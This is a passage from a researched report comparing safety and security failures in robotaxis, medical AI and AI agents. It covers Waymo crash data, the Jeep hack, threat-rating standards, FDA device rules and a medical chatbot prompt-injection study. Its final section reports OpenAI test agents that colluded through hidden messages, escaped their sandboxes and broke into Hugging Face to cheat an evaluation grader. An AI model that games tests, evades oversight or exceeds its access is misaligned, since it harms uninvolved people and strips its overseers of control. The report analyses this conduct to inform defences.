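| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, with a cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals, which are not Waymo's own, assume that crashes occur independently and that the human crash rate is exact, so the true intervals are somewhat wider.

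Waymo counts every crash in which something touched its car on the road, whoever was at fault, and classifies the crash by the worst injury to anyone involved. A pedestrian's broken leg counts as much as a passenger's. The figures for human drivers come from police reports, which miss about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should in those two comparisons. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to human drivers' crashes in the districts where its cars drive most.

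The unit is crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. The second rate is the fair comparison for a driverless car that hits somebody after 100 miles. Using the first would make the driverless car look twice as dangerous as the human drivers.

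Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, checked the comparison by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, they read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these incidents in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%), but this estimate is based on only 14 Waymo crashes.

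The two studies agree closely overall, but less so in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the rates in the IIHS study imply a reduction of 76%. Waymo assumes that human drivers would have had 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 used in the IIHS study. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest presumably comes from location, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and Waymo's is weighted towards the busiest streets. Waymo's choice is reasonable because its cars drive on those streets, but it has a large effect on the estimated reduction. In both studies, the cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

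### What the crash rate leaves out

Newer cars explain little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent models. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent. The results partly answer critics who object that crash comparisons set new cars full of sensors against a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, and so mostly show that automatic emergency braking works.

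Teoh and colleagues point out that about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes they studied were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. A city may count that as a benefit, but a passenger can't use it to judge how safe the ride is. They also warn that a lower crash rate than humans have does not by itself make a car "safe", since the human average includes drunk and reckless drivers. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results are weak evidence of how safe the cars would be on a rural road in snow.

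According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards of averages can serve as public relations and understate rare situations, traffic jams and minor incidents. Traffic jams matter most here because a stalled car can delay an ambulance without hitting anything. The patient may suffer badly, but the crash rate does not change.

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to compare crashes per mile. For other companies, researchers can compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every operator that files federal reports. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, the cars may be relatively good at intersections. But a company that crashed twice as often in every situation would have the same mix, so this method cannot replace mileage data.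 IIHS president David Harkey has called current federal data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

### The 275 million miles

Deaths are too rare to measure quickly. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report published by the RAND Corporation in 2016, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the inputs: a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 95% confidence, and no deaths during the test. The arithmetic is that of the rule of three, with miles in place of prompts. The distance $n$ over which cars with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of causing no deaths is

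$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Proving that the cars are safer than human drivers, rather than just no worse, takes far more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles to prove a 20% improvement, but criticises the statistical model behind it as inaccurate when crashes are few.

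In 2016 no developer had logged much more than a million autonomous miles, and 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed over 12 years to drive RAND's 275 million miles. Waymo has now driven nearly that far, including about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, but it may not be close to passing RAND's test. It does not report fatal crashes separately from serious injuries, and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. RAND's rate for human drivers also covers all American roads, including the freeways that Waymo leaves out of its comparison.

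The miles also come from many versions of the software. A new version could introduce a fault that the earlier miles would not reveal. Medical regulators face the same problem when makers update approved devices. Waymo pools the versions because splitting them would leave too few miles in each group. It judges each new version before release using simulations and other tests.

One objection to Kalra and Paddock relies on those other tests. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for system safety engineers, argues that nobody would build such a car without good reasons to trust it beforehand, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. This is a fairer account of how engineers reason, but it makes the case for safety depend more on evidence from before the driving started, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

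### The Jeep recall

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* recounts that they got in through the entertainment system and disabled the transmission and later the brakes, and that the Jeep ended up in a ditch. The Jeep had a human driver, but the attack reached the controls that a driverless car's software would operate.

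The flaw had not shown up in any accident record. FCA US (2015), the Fiat Chrysler company that made the car, told regulators that it knew of no related complaints, warranty claims, crashes or injuries. NHTSA's file on the case also lists no complaints, crashes, injuries or deaths, only one incident under "Other", which is the researchers' demonstration. Some of the vehicles had been on the road for three years. If each had driven only 10,000 miles, together they would have covered 14 billion miles, about 50 times Waymo's total.

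FCA US argued that the vulnerability was not a defect, but NHTSA asked for a recall on the day the journalist's article appeared, and the company filed one two days later. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) gives the number of vehicles as 1,416,903.

FCA US (2015) later disclosed in a filing that an outside firm had reported a potential vulnerability in these radios in January 2014, after a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. A communications port that should have been closed was accepting commands without checking who sent them. A few specialists had found in one test a flaw that billions of miles of driving could not reveal. The recall came 18 months after the firm's report.

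The publicity then prompted owners to report suspected hacking. NHTSA reviewed 30 such reports, and *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, a copy of its closing summary, shows that 26 arrived after the article. Most concerned radios, navigation or air conditioning, and NHTSA confirmed none as an attack. These reports were therefore a poor guide to the danger, because few came before the article and the later ones revealed no attacks.

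Sprint's mobile network had exposed many cars at once, but it also let Sprint respond quickly by blocking access to the open port across the country, without waiting for owners to act. Updating the cars themselves took much longer. FCA US had repaired 38% of them by its October 2015 report and 80% by the following July, according to its *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016).

### Rating an attack that nobody has made

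Miles driven don't predict attacks, so carmakers rate possible attacks in advance. The international standard, ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), calls this procedure threat analysis and risk assessment. Engineers start by listing assets, such as data or control signals, whose confidentiality, integrity or availability matters. For each asset, they describe the harm to road users if it loses one of those properties (a damage scenario) and what an attacker might do to cause that harm (a threat scenario).

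The engineers then rate the impact of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe for safety, finances, operations and privacy. They work out the steps of a possible attack and rate its feasibility from very low to high. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, which helps them decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (with an insurer, for instance) or accept it.

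In an invented example, a robotaxi's braking computer can receive messages from the car's mobile data connection. The asset is the integrity of the brake commands. The damage scenario is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, and the threat scenario is that an attacker sends forged commands over the mobile network. The safety impact is severe because the pedestrian could die, and the operational impact is severe because the car loses an essential function. The financial impact might be major for someone who can no longer work. The privacy impact is negligible if the attacker learns nothing about anybody.

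One way to rate an attack's feasibility is to add up points for the effort it requires, so harder attacks get more points. The table uses the example scales in the standard's annexes.

| | First attacker | After someone publishes the method |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Over six months: 19 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Several experts: 8 | One proficient person: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
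| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 34 | 4 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High |
| Risk value for a severe impact | 2 | 5 |

The car is the same in both columns, but its risk value rises from 2 to 5 when somebody posts instructions online, even with no additional miles or crashes. An assessment made before the car went on sale can therefore suddenly become out of date, so the manufacturer has to keep watching for new attacks for as long as people use the car.

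The first column also understates the risk to a fleet. Six months of work by several experts is a lot of effort to attack one car, but not to attack 4,000 cars that run the same software. The four impact categories cover the effects on road users but not the number of vehicles one attack can reach. Manufacturers may add their own criteria, and those for robotaxis should include this number.

A companion standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers hazards that involve neither a fault nor an attacker. For example, a camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian in front of a low sun. Engineers look for triggering conditions like low sun and try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Test miles help with both because they include sun, rain and odd road layouts in proportion to how common these are. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a person misunderstanding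 what the car can do, but not deliberate attacks, which are covered by ISO/SAE 21434.

### One car at a time or all at once

Most crashes harm a few people in one place. The victims are often outside the driverless car. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of 183) were rear-end collisions. An attack exploiting a vulnerability shared across a fleet could harm people throughout a city in the same minute, including people far from any driverless car who need a road that one is blocking.

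If each of a city's 4,000 robotaxis independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure each year, the expected number of failures would be four a year. It would also be four if there were instead a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an attacker made all 4,000 fail together.

A passenger who always rode in the same car would face a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of a failure in both cases. The injuries might be worse in the second, though, because every ambulance in the city would already be busy.

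If each failure costs $1 million, an insurer's expected cost is $4 million a year whether the cars fail independently or all at once. With independent failures, the insurer would pay $10 million or less in about 99.7% of years, so it could set a premium and keep a modest reserve. With simultaneous failure, it would pay nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $4 billion in the other. A premium of $4 million a year would match the average cost, but a $4 billion payment would still bankrupt the insurer, so it would probably cap its payments or exclude such attacks. Injured people might then have to recover their losses from the operator, if it could pay.

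The city can handle four failures spread over a year with the crews it already has. It can't keep enough ambulances and tow trucks for 4,000 failures at once, so it has to plan for that separately, for instance by requiring a way to clear the cars from main roads or limiting how many cars run the same software.

The second risk would also rarely appear in the crash record. A city exposed to it would have a 95% chance of going 50 years without a failure, while a city exposed to the first risk would have only a 2% chance of going one year without one. On crash statistics alone, the city exposed to the second risk would look safer, even though it could lose its whole fleet in an afternoon.

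A whole fleet can fail at once without an attack. A faulty update can reach every car, and a single crash can lead an operator to take all its cars off the road. In October 2023, a car run by Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise stopped all driverless operation that month. An attacker, however, can choose when the fleet fails, such as during rush hour or an evacuation.

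### When stopping is the weakness

A driverless car usually slows down and stops when its software cannot determine what to do. This protects pedestrians, because a stationary car is much less likely to kill anyone than a moving one that cannot detect its surroundings reliably. It also means that anyone who can put the software in that state can stop the car.

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed the expansion of robotaxis began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo cars. The cars switched on their hazard lights and did not move until someone removed the cone. The activists needed no computer skills, and the cars behaved as their designers intended. This was still a security failure, because people deliberately put the cars out of service, which is an attack on availability. Crash rates do not include it. If the wind had blown the cone there, it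 would have been an operating hazard of the kind ISO 21448 covers.

People have since found other ways to exploit the cars' caution. In 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo and asked the passenger for her phone number while she filmed them. The car waited for them to move, which protected them but left her exposed. In 2025, a prankster got about 50 people to order Waymos to the same dead-end street at the same time. They used the app as any customer would, so a search for software vulnerabilities would not have predicted the jam.

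A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 had a similar effect without anyone intending it. Traffic lights went dark, many Waymos stopped at junctions, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm, and that these requests had arrived faster than staff could answer them. Suppose 40 workers can each answer 20 requests an hour. If 2,000 cars send requests at once, the last will wait two and a half hours. An attacker who knew this could cause similar delays by making enough cars request help at once, without breaking into any of them.

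It is safer to shorten a car's stop than to prevent it. A car that drove on with a cone over its sensors might hit someone, and one that pushed past people standing in its way would endanger everyone on foot. An operator can let cars pull over before they signal for help, give passengers in trouble a quick way to reach a person, and hire enough staff for a bad day rather than an average one. A city could ask operators to report how long their cars block traffic per million miles of normal service, and to show in a drill how quickly they can clear the streets when several hundred cars stop at once.

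## Medical AI: diagnostic errors and attacks on hospitals

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but medical device makers need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell all but the simplest devices. The same rules apply to much of the software that reads scans or predicts illness. The rules originally covered accidents, and the FDA and Congress later extended them to attacks.

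### How device safety rules came to cover attacks

Device makers already had a standard procedure for managing the risk of accidents, in the international standard ISO 14971. They list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, reduce the risks and keep monitoring the product after it goes on sale. In October 2014 the FDA issued guidance on the cybersecurity information it wanted to see before approving a device. *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) covers devices already in use. Manufacturers do not have to follow this guidance if they meet the law's requirements in another way.

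Congress made some of the duties binding in December 2022, when it added section 524B to the main US law on food, drugs and devices. Since March 2023 the section has applied to new submissions for any "cyber device", meaning a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. In its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA interprets this definition broadly, counting even a USB port used only for servicing as an ability to connect. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the February 2026 revision of the guidance as a minor update to match a new regulation on quality management.

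| Heading | What the law requires | What the FDA recommends submitting |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses found after release | A plan to monitor, identify and address them in a reasonable time, and to disclose them | Who is responsible, which sources they watch, how often they test, how fast they can deliver patches |
| Secure design and upkeep | Processes that give reasonable assurance of security; regular patches, and urgent ones for critical vulnerabilities | Threat model, security risk assessment, diagrams of the system and its connections, test reports |
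| Software components | A list of all commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components | How well each supplier still supports its component, when support ends, and any known vulnerabilities |

The FDA wants manufacturers to assess safety and security risks separately. The agency considers it impossible to calculate the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from past data, so manufacturers instead rate how easily someone could exploit a weakness. A fault that briefly freezes a monitor may be acceptable if a nurse triggers it occasionally, but not if an attacker could trigger it continuously.

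### Measuring diagnostic errors

A diagnostic model's accuracy is usually described by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. If a model reads scans from 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have cancer, and flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Only 40 of the 135 flagged patients (30%) have cancer. If the same model screened a population with five cancers per 1,000 people, only about 4% of the people it flagged would have the disease. A hospital therefore can't assume that false alarms will make up the same share of flagged cases as they did in the developer's tests.

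Sensitivity is also easy to overestimate. If the hospital does further tests only on the 135 flagged patients, it will find only the 40 cancers the model caught, and the model's sensitivity will appear to be 100%. The other ten patients with cancer will go home, and they will be counted only if somebody follows up the patients the model cleared.

Measuring sensitivity for a patient group requires enough patients in that group who have the disease. If a tenth of the 1,000 patients belong to a minority, the test will include only about five cancers from that group, and one additional miss will lower the group's measured sensitivity by 20 percentage points.

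Manufacturers must report to the FDA when a device on the market may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. These reports depend on someone connecting the harm with the device.

### A sepsis model in use

Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, developed a model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although it had no FDA clearance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

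At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33% and its specificity was 83%. It generated alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those stays involved sepsis. A warning could have helped most when doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, but only 183 of the sepsis cases it caught were of this kind.

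Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model before using it, as hospitals were supposed to do. Tuning the threshold can reduce missed cases but increase false alarms, or the reverse. Wong and colleagues also calculated a measure that does not depend on the threshold: the probability that the model would give a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than one without. It was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Retraining the model on a hospital's own patients might raise it.

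Part of the explanation may be that the model's predictions reflected what doctors already suspected. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model did no better than chance at Michigan once they excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness. Both studies come from one university hospital, so the figures may differ elsewhere.

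### Measuring a device's security

Threat modelling for a medical device works much as it does for a car, except that the manufacturer has little control over where the device is used. The FDA recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital's network and can alter, block or repeat messages. It also asks for a separate analysis of attacks that could harm many patients at once. In its example, all the bedside monitors on a ward restart at the same time, and there are too few staff to watch every patient.

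A software bill of materials lists the software components in a device. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a hospital with these lists for all its devices can search them for that component instead of phoning each manufacturer.

Penetration tests show what skilled people can break. The FDA asks for reports that describe the testers' independence and expertise, the scope and length of the test, the methods and the findings. Readers need these details to judge how strongly a failed attack suggests that the device is secure. But the reports go to the FDA, and its suggestions for what to tell users include the component list and the device's open network ports but not penetration test results, so a hospital that wants the results will probably have to ask for them.

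When a vulnerability turns up in a device already on sale, the manufacturer rates how easy it is to exploit and how badly it could hurt a patient. The severity scale runs from "negligible" (temporary discomfort) to "catastrophic" (death). The FDA suggests rating exploitability with a public scoring system, of the kind used to score EchoLeak at 9.3. The manufacturer then has to decide whether the risk is "controlled", meaning acceptably low, or "uncontrolled".

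This decision leaves out patients whose confidential information is exposed. The FDA does not count that exposure as patient harm, because other laws cover medical privacy. In one of its examples, a misconfigured database lets an outsider read patients' health information but not change it, and the manufacturer classes the risk as controlled. That is correct under the FDA's definition, but a patient whose HIV status appeared online would probably still feel harmed. Judging how well a device protects patients' records therefore also requires its confidentiality score.

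None of these measures shows how vulnerable the AI model itself is to errors caused by altered input. According to the standards body AAMI (2026), the FDA has recently recognised AAMI's guidance on security threats specific to machine learning devices. The guidance covers attacks from data collection to maintenance.

### Attacks on the model and attacks on the hospital

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested whether hidden instructions could make chatbots recommend dangerous treatments. They ran 216 simulated conversations between a patient and one of three small commercial models, and injected instructions into half of the conversations. The attack succeeded in 102 of those 108 conversations (94%) and still affected later answers in 75 (69%). In the most dangerous scenarios, which included drugs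 known to cause birth defects, it succeeded 33 times out of 36.

The models were general chatbots, not FDA-authorised devices, and their developers have since released newer ones. The attacker also needed a way to insert text into somebody else's conversation, and the study did not measure how hard that would be in a clinic. The study shows that these models offered little resistance once the text had been inserted.

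There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker manipulating a deployed clinical AI model to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, but cyberattacks on hospitals are common. In most of them, criminals encrypt the hospital's files and demand a ransom. Any AI model on the network stops working along with everything else, even if the criminals don't know it exists.

These attacks can seriously harm patients. The FDA cites a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. One woman died after a longer ambulance journey, though prosecutors concluded that they could not show the delay had caused her death. In June 2024, an attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, led two hospital trusts to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. One of the trusts, King's College Hospital, later said that a long wait for a blood test result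 had contributed to a patient's death.

A hospital buying a diagnostic model should ask whether someone could fool the model and what happens when it is unavailable. If its radiologists rely on the model to decide which scans to read first, they need a way to decide without it.

### Who finds out

A misread scan usually harms one patient, who may never learn of it. If a model misses a small tumour and the doctor agrees with the model, the patient goes home reassured. If another hospital finds the cancer two years later, the old scan may go unchecked, and the patient may assume the tumour is new. An outage caused by an attack can affect hundreds of people at once, and staff and patients notice it quickly. A data theft can go unnoticed for months, but US law requires hospitals to notify patients once they discover a breach of unprotected health information.

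This difference distorts any comparison based on recorded harm. Suppose that in one year a hospital's model contributes to 100 missed cancers, and a cyberattack delays treatment for 100 other patients. If the hospital learns about five of the missed cancers and all of the delays, its records will show that the attack harmed 20 times as many people as the model did. Managers who set budgets from those records would spend too little on checking the model.

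The records can also mislead about which patients the model serves badly. Suppose it misses 10% of cancers in one group and 20% in another. Patients in the first group see doctors often, so half of their missed cancers are later recorded as errors, compared with only a fifth in the second group. The recorded miss rates will be 5% and 4%, so the model will appear slightly more accurate for the second group even though it misses their cancers twice as often.

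The lack of documented attacks on clinical models is a good reason to put ransomware first when planning defences, but it is weaker evidence that such attacks never happen, because they would be hard to recognise. Hospitals learn of ransomware when the attackers demand payment. An altered scan that led to a wrong diagnosis would look like an ordinary mistake, and the hospital would probably record it as one, if at all.

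The problem will matter more if the FDA changes how it reviews generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August 2026 discussion paper in which the agency considers accepting more uncertainty before medical devices that use generative AI go on sale and relying more on monitoring afterwards. The agency would assess these devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors. The discussion paper sets no requirements, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

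More monitoring makes sense for products that can change after release. But the FDA acknowledges that some users may not recognise a wrong output, and people can't report errors they haven't noticed, so monitoring that relied on complaints would miss most of the harm. A better system would randomly sample patients whom the device had cleared and check months later whether they were in fact well.

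### A fast fix or a validated one

To protect patients, security engineers want to fix a serious vulnerability within days, before attackers use it. Clinical researchers are trying to protect the same patients, but they want to test a changed device before anyone relies on it, which can take months.

Suppose a model flags brain scans that show bleeding so that radiologists read them first. A researcher reports a flaw in the component that opens image files. A doctored file could let an outsider take over the program and suppress its warnings. The flaw is easy to exploit and a patient could die, so the risk is uncontrolled.

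The FDA normally requires manufacturers to report such a vulnerability. It doesn't intend to enforce this requirement if nobody is known to have died or been seriously harmed and the manufacturer belongs to a group that shares information about threats. To qualify, the manufacturer must also tell customers within 30 days what the problem is and how to reduce the risk in the meantime, and deliver a tested fix within 60 days. For cyber devices, the 2022 law separately requires patches for critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible.

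The manufacturer could begin by telling hospitals to accept files only from their own scanners. Hospitals could do this the same day, but patients whose scans come from a smaller clinic would go without the model until the patch arrived, and some might wait longer for a diagnosis. The FDA advises that a temporary measure should not create more risk than the vulnerability did.

Whether the patch needs the FDA's approval depends on what it changes. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains when a modified device needs a new submission. According to National Law Review, a manufacturer that changes software solely to strengthen cybersecurity only has to document its reasoning. It needs a new 510(k) if the change introduces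 a risk of significant harm that the existing device does not adequately control. Under the 2016 draft, security updates counted as minor if they did not affect other aspects of the device, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

Even when a patch is exempt from the FDA's review, the FDA still expects the manufacturer to check that it works and creates no new dangers. In the example, the repaired component might decode images slightly differently, which could change the model's results. The manufacturer could run the old and new versions on 5,000 stored scans overnight. If every result matched, the rule of three would put the share of similar scans with a different result below about 0.06%, and the original clinical evidence would still apply. If some results differed, the manufacturer would have to test both versions on scans with a known diagnosis to see whether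 the new one missed more bleeding.

The rules work well for this kind of flaw because it lies in the software around the model, but they work less well for weaknesses in the model itself. If attackers can hide bleeding from the model by altering an image in a way no radiologist would notice, the manufacturer may need to retrain the model, which could change its sensitivity for every group of patients. Even a change made purely for security would then need clinical evidence and quite possibly a new 510(k).

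Retraining for security can also help with safety. Qi and colleagues cite research in which a defence that attackers had learned to bypass still made image classifiers more reliable on images with ordinary distortions. But a manufacturer can't assume this benefit and would have to measure it.

Conversely, a manufacturer that retrains a model to catch more bleeding might also make it easier to fool, even if its connections stay the same. The FDA lists algorithm changes that don't alter the software's structure or connections among those unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and asks for less security documentation when a manufacturer submits one. This is reasonable for conventional programs, but retraining a model might introduce a weakness that the manufacturer doesn't know about. The agency says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, but someone has to test the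 retrained model to discover them.

Manufacturers can avoid some of the delay with a "predetermined change control plan", which the FDA can approve along with the device under another provision of the 2022 legislation. The plan describes future changes and the tests each must pass, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. The maker of the brain scan model could include retraining against altered images, with a minimum sensitivity for each patient group. But the plan could not cover an attack that nobody had thought of, so hospitals would still need a temporary measure, such as having radiologists read every scan in order of arrival until the new version had passed its tests.

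## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in: one company's safety failure, another's security failure

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to classify than most of the failures described so far, where it is fairly clear whether an attacker was involved. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and no human had told them to attack anyone. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI calls their actions "unintended". Hugging Face, which at first did not know where the agents came from, reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

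### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments that should have cut them off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the most they could do.

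Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat, and in the process discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service meant for downloading software. OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among the 198 that no model had solved.

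OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what the agents did next. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

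The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues, who studied the models' written reasoning, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended method. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. OpenAI had never set up such a grader, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), also describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation. None of these accounts suggests that the agents set out to harm the company.

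| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did | What Hugging Face noticed or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving messages and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this | |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared service | Responders traced an alert to the test and let it continue | |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Rebuilt it, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing | |
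| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | | Detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
| 16–17 July | | Asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected | Disclosed the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert and found the connection | Confirmed that the evidence matched |

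OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The most telling warning came in early July, when OpenAI's responders found after the outage that agents had taken control of the shared service. The responders correctly repaired the service and told its maker about the flaw. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents. OpenAI treated the episode as a weakness in its software, when it was also a fault in how its models behaved, and resumed the same tests with agents that had the same tendencies. By the next day, agents had found another way out.

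Hugging Face noticed the break-in a week before OpenAI knew it was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI was still making enquiries as a worried customer. Three days later it sent Hugging Face some stolen credentials that its investigation had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. OpenAI's discovery owed much to luck, because the alert that started its investigation concerned damage to its own systems that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not damaged those systems, OpenAI might have learned of its role much later, perhaps from Hugging Face.

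OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and the next incident may look different.

### Who was harmed

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained credentials for several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens.

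Several of the people affected had no connection with the test. The agents used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They downloaded a 731 MB private file from one user's account and copied rows from private datasets. They also took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and stored material in someone's account at a company OpenAI does not name.

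OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Even if this is entirely accurate, the incident injured third parties, which shows that the harm a developer's models cause may have little to do with its customers. Those third parties could not have learned from OpenAI's contracts or product tests that they were exposed to a research model they had never heard of.

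### Whose intention counts

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by whether the harm is intended. They don't specify whose intention matters, because security engineers could usually assume that an attacker was a person. If only human intentions count, the break-in was an accident and Hugging Face suffered no security failure. That is hard to accept, since an intruder had its credentials and private code, and Hugging Face needed the same defences and repairs as if the intruder had been a criminal.

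If the agents' aims count too, the break-in was an attack. There is good evidence that the agents acted with a purpose, at least in the sense that matters to an engineer. They chose actions because those actions got past a barrier, and when OpenAI closed one route, they found another. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. A forum copy of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, includes reasoning from one agent, which called the activity malicious and took no part in it.

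The agents adjusted to the defences they met, like Eve and unlike noise on a line. Protection against accidents would therefore not have stopped them, whether or not a language model can truly intend anything.

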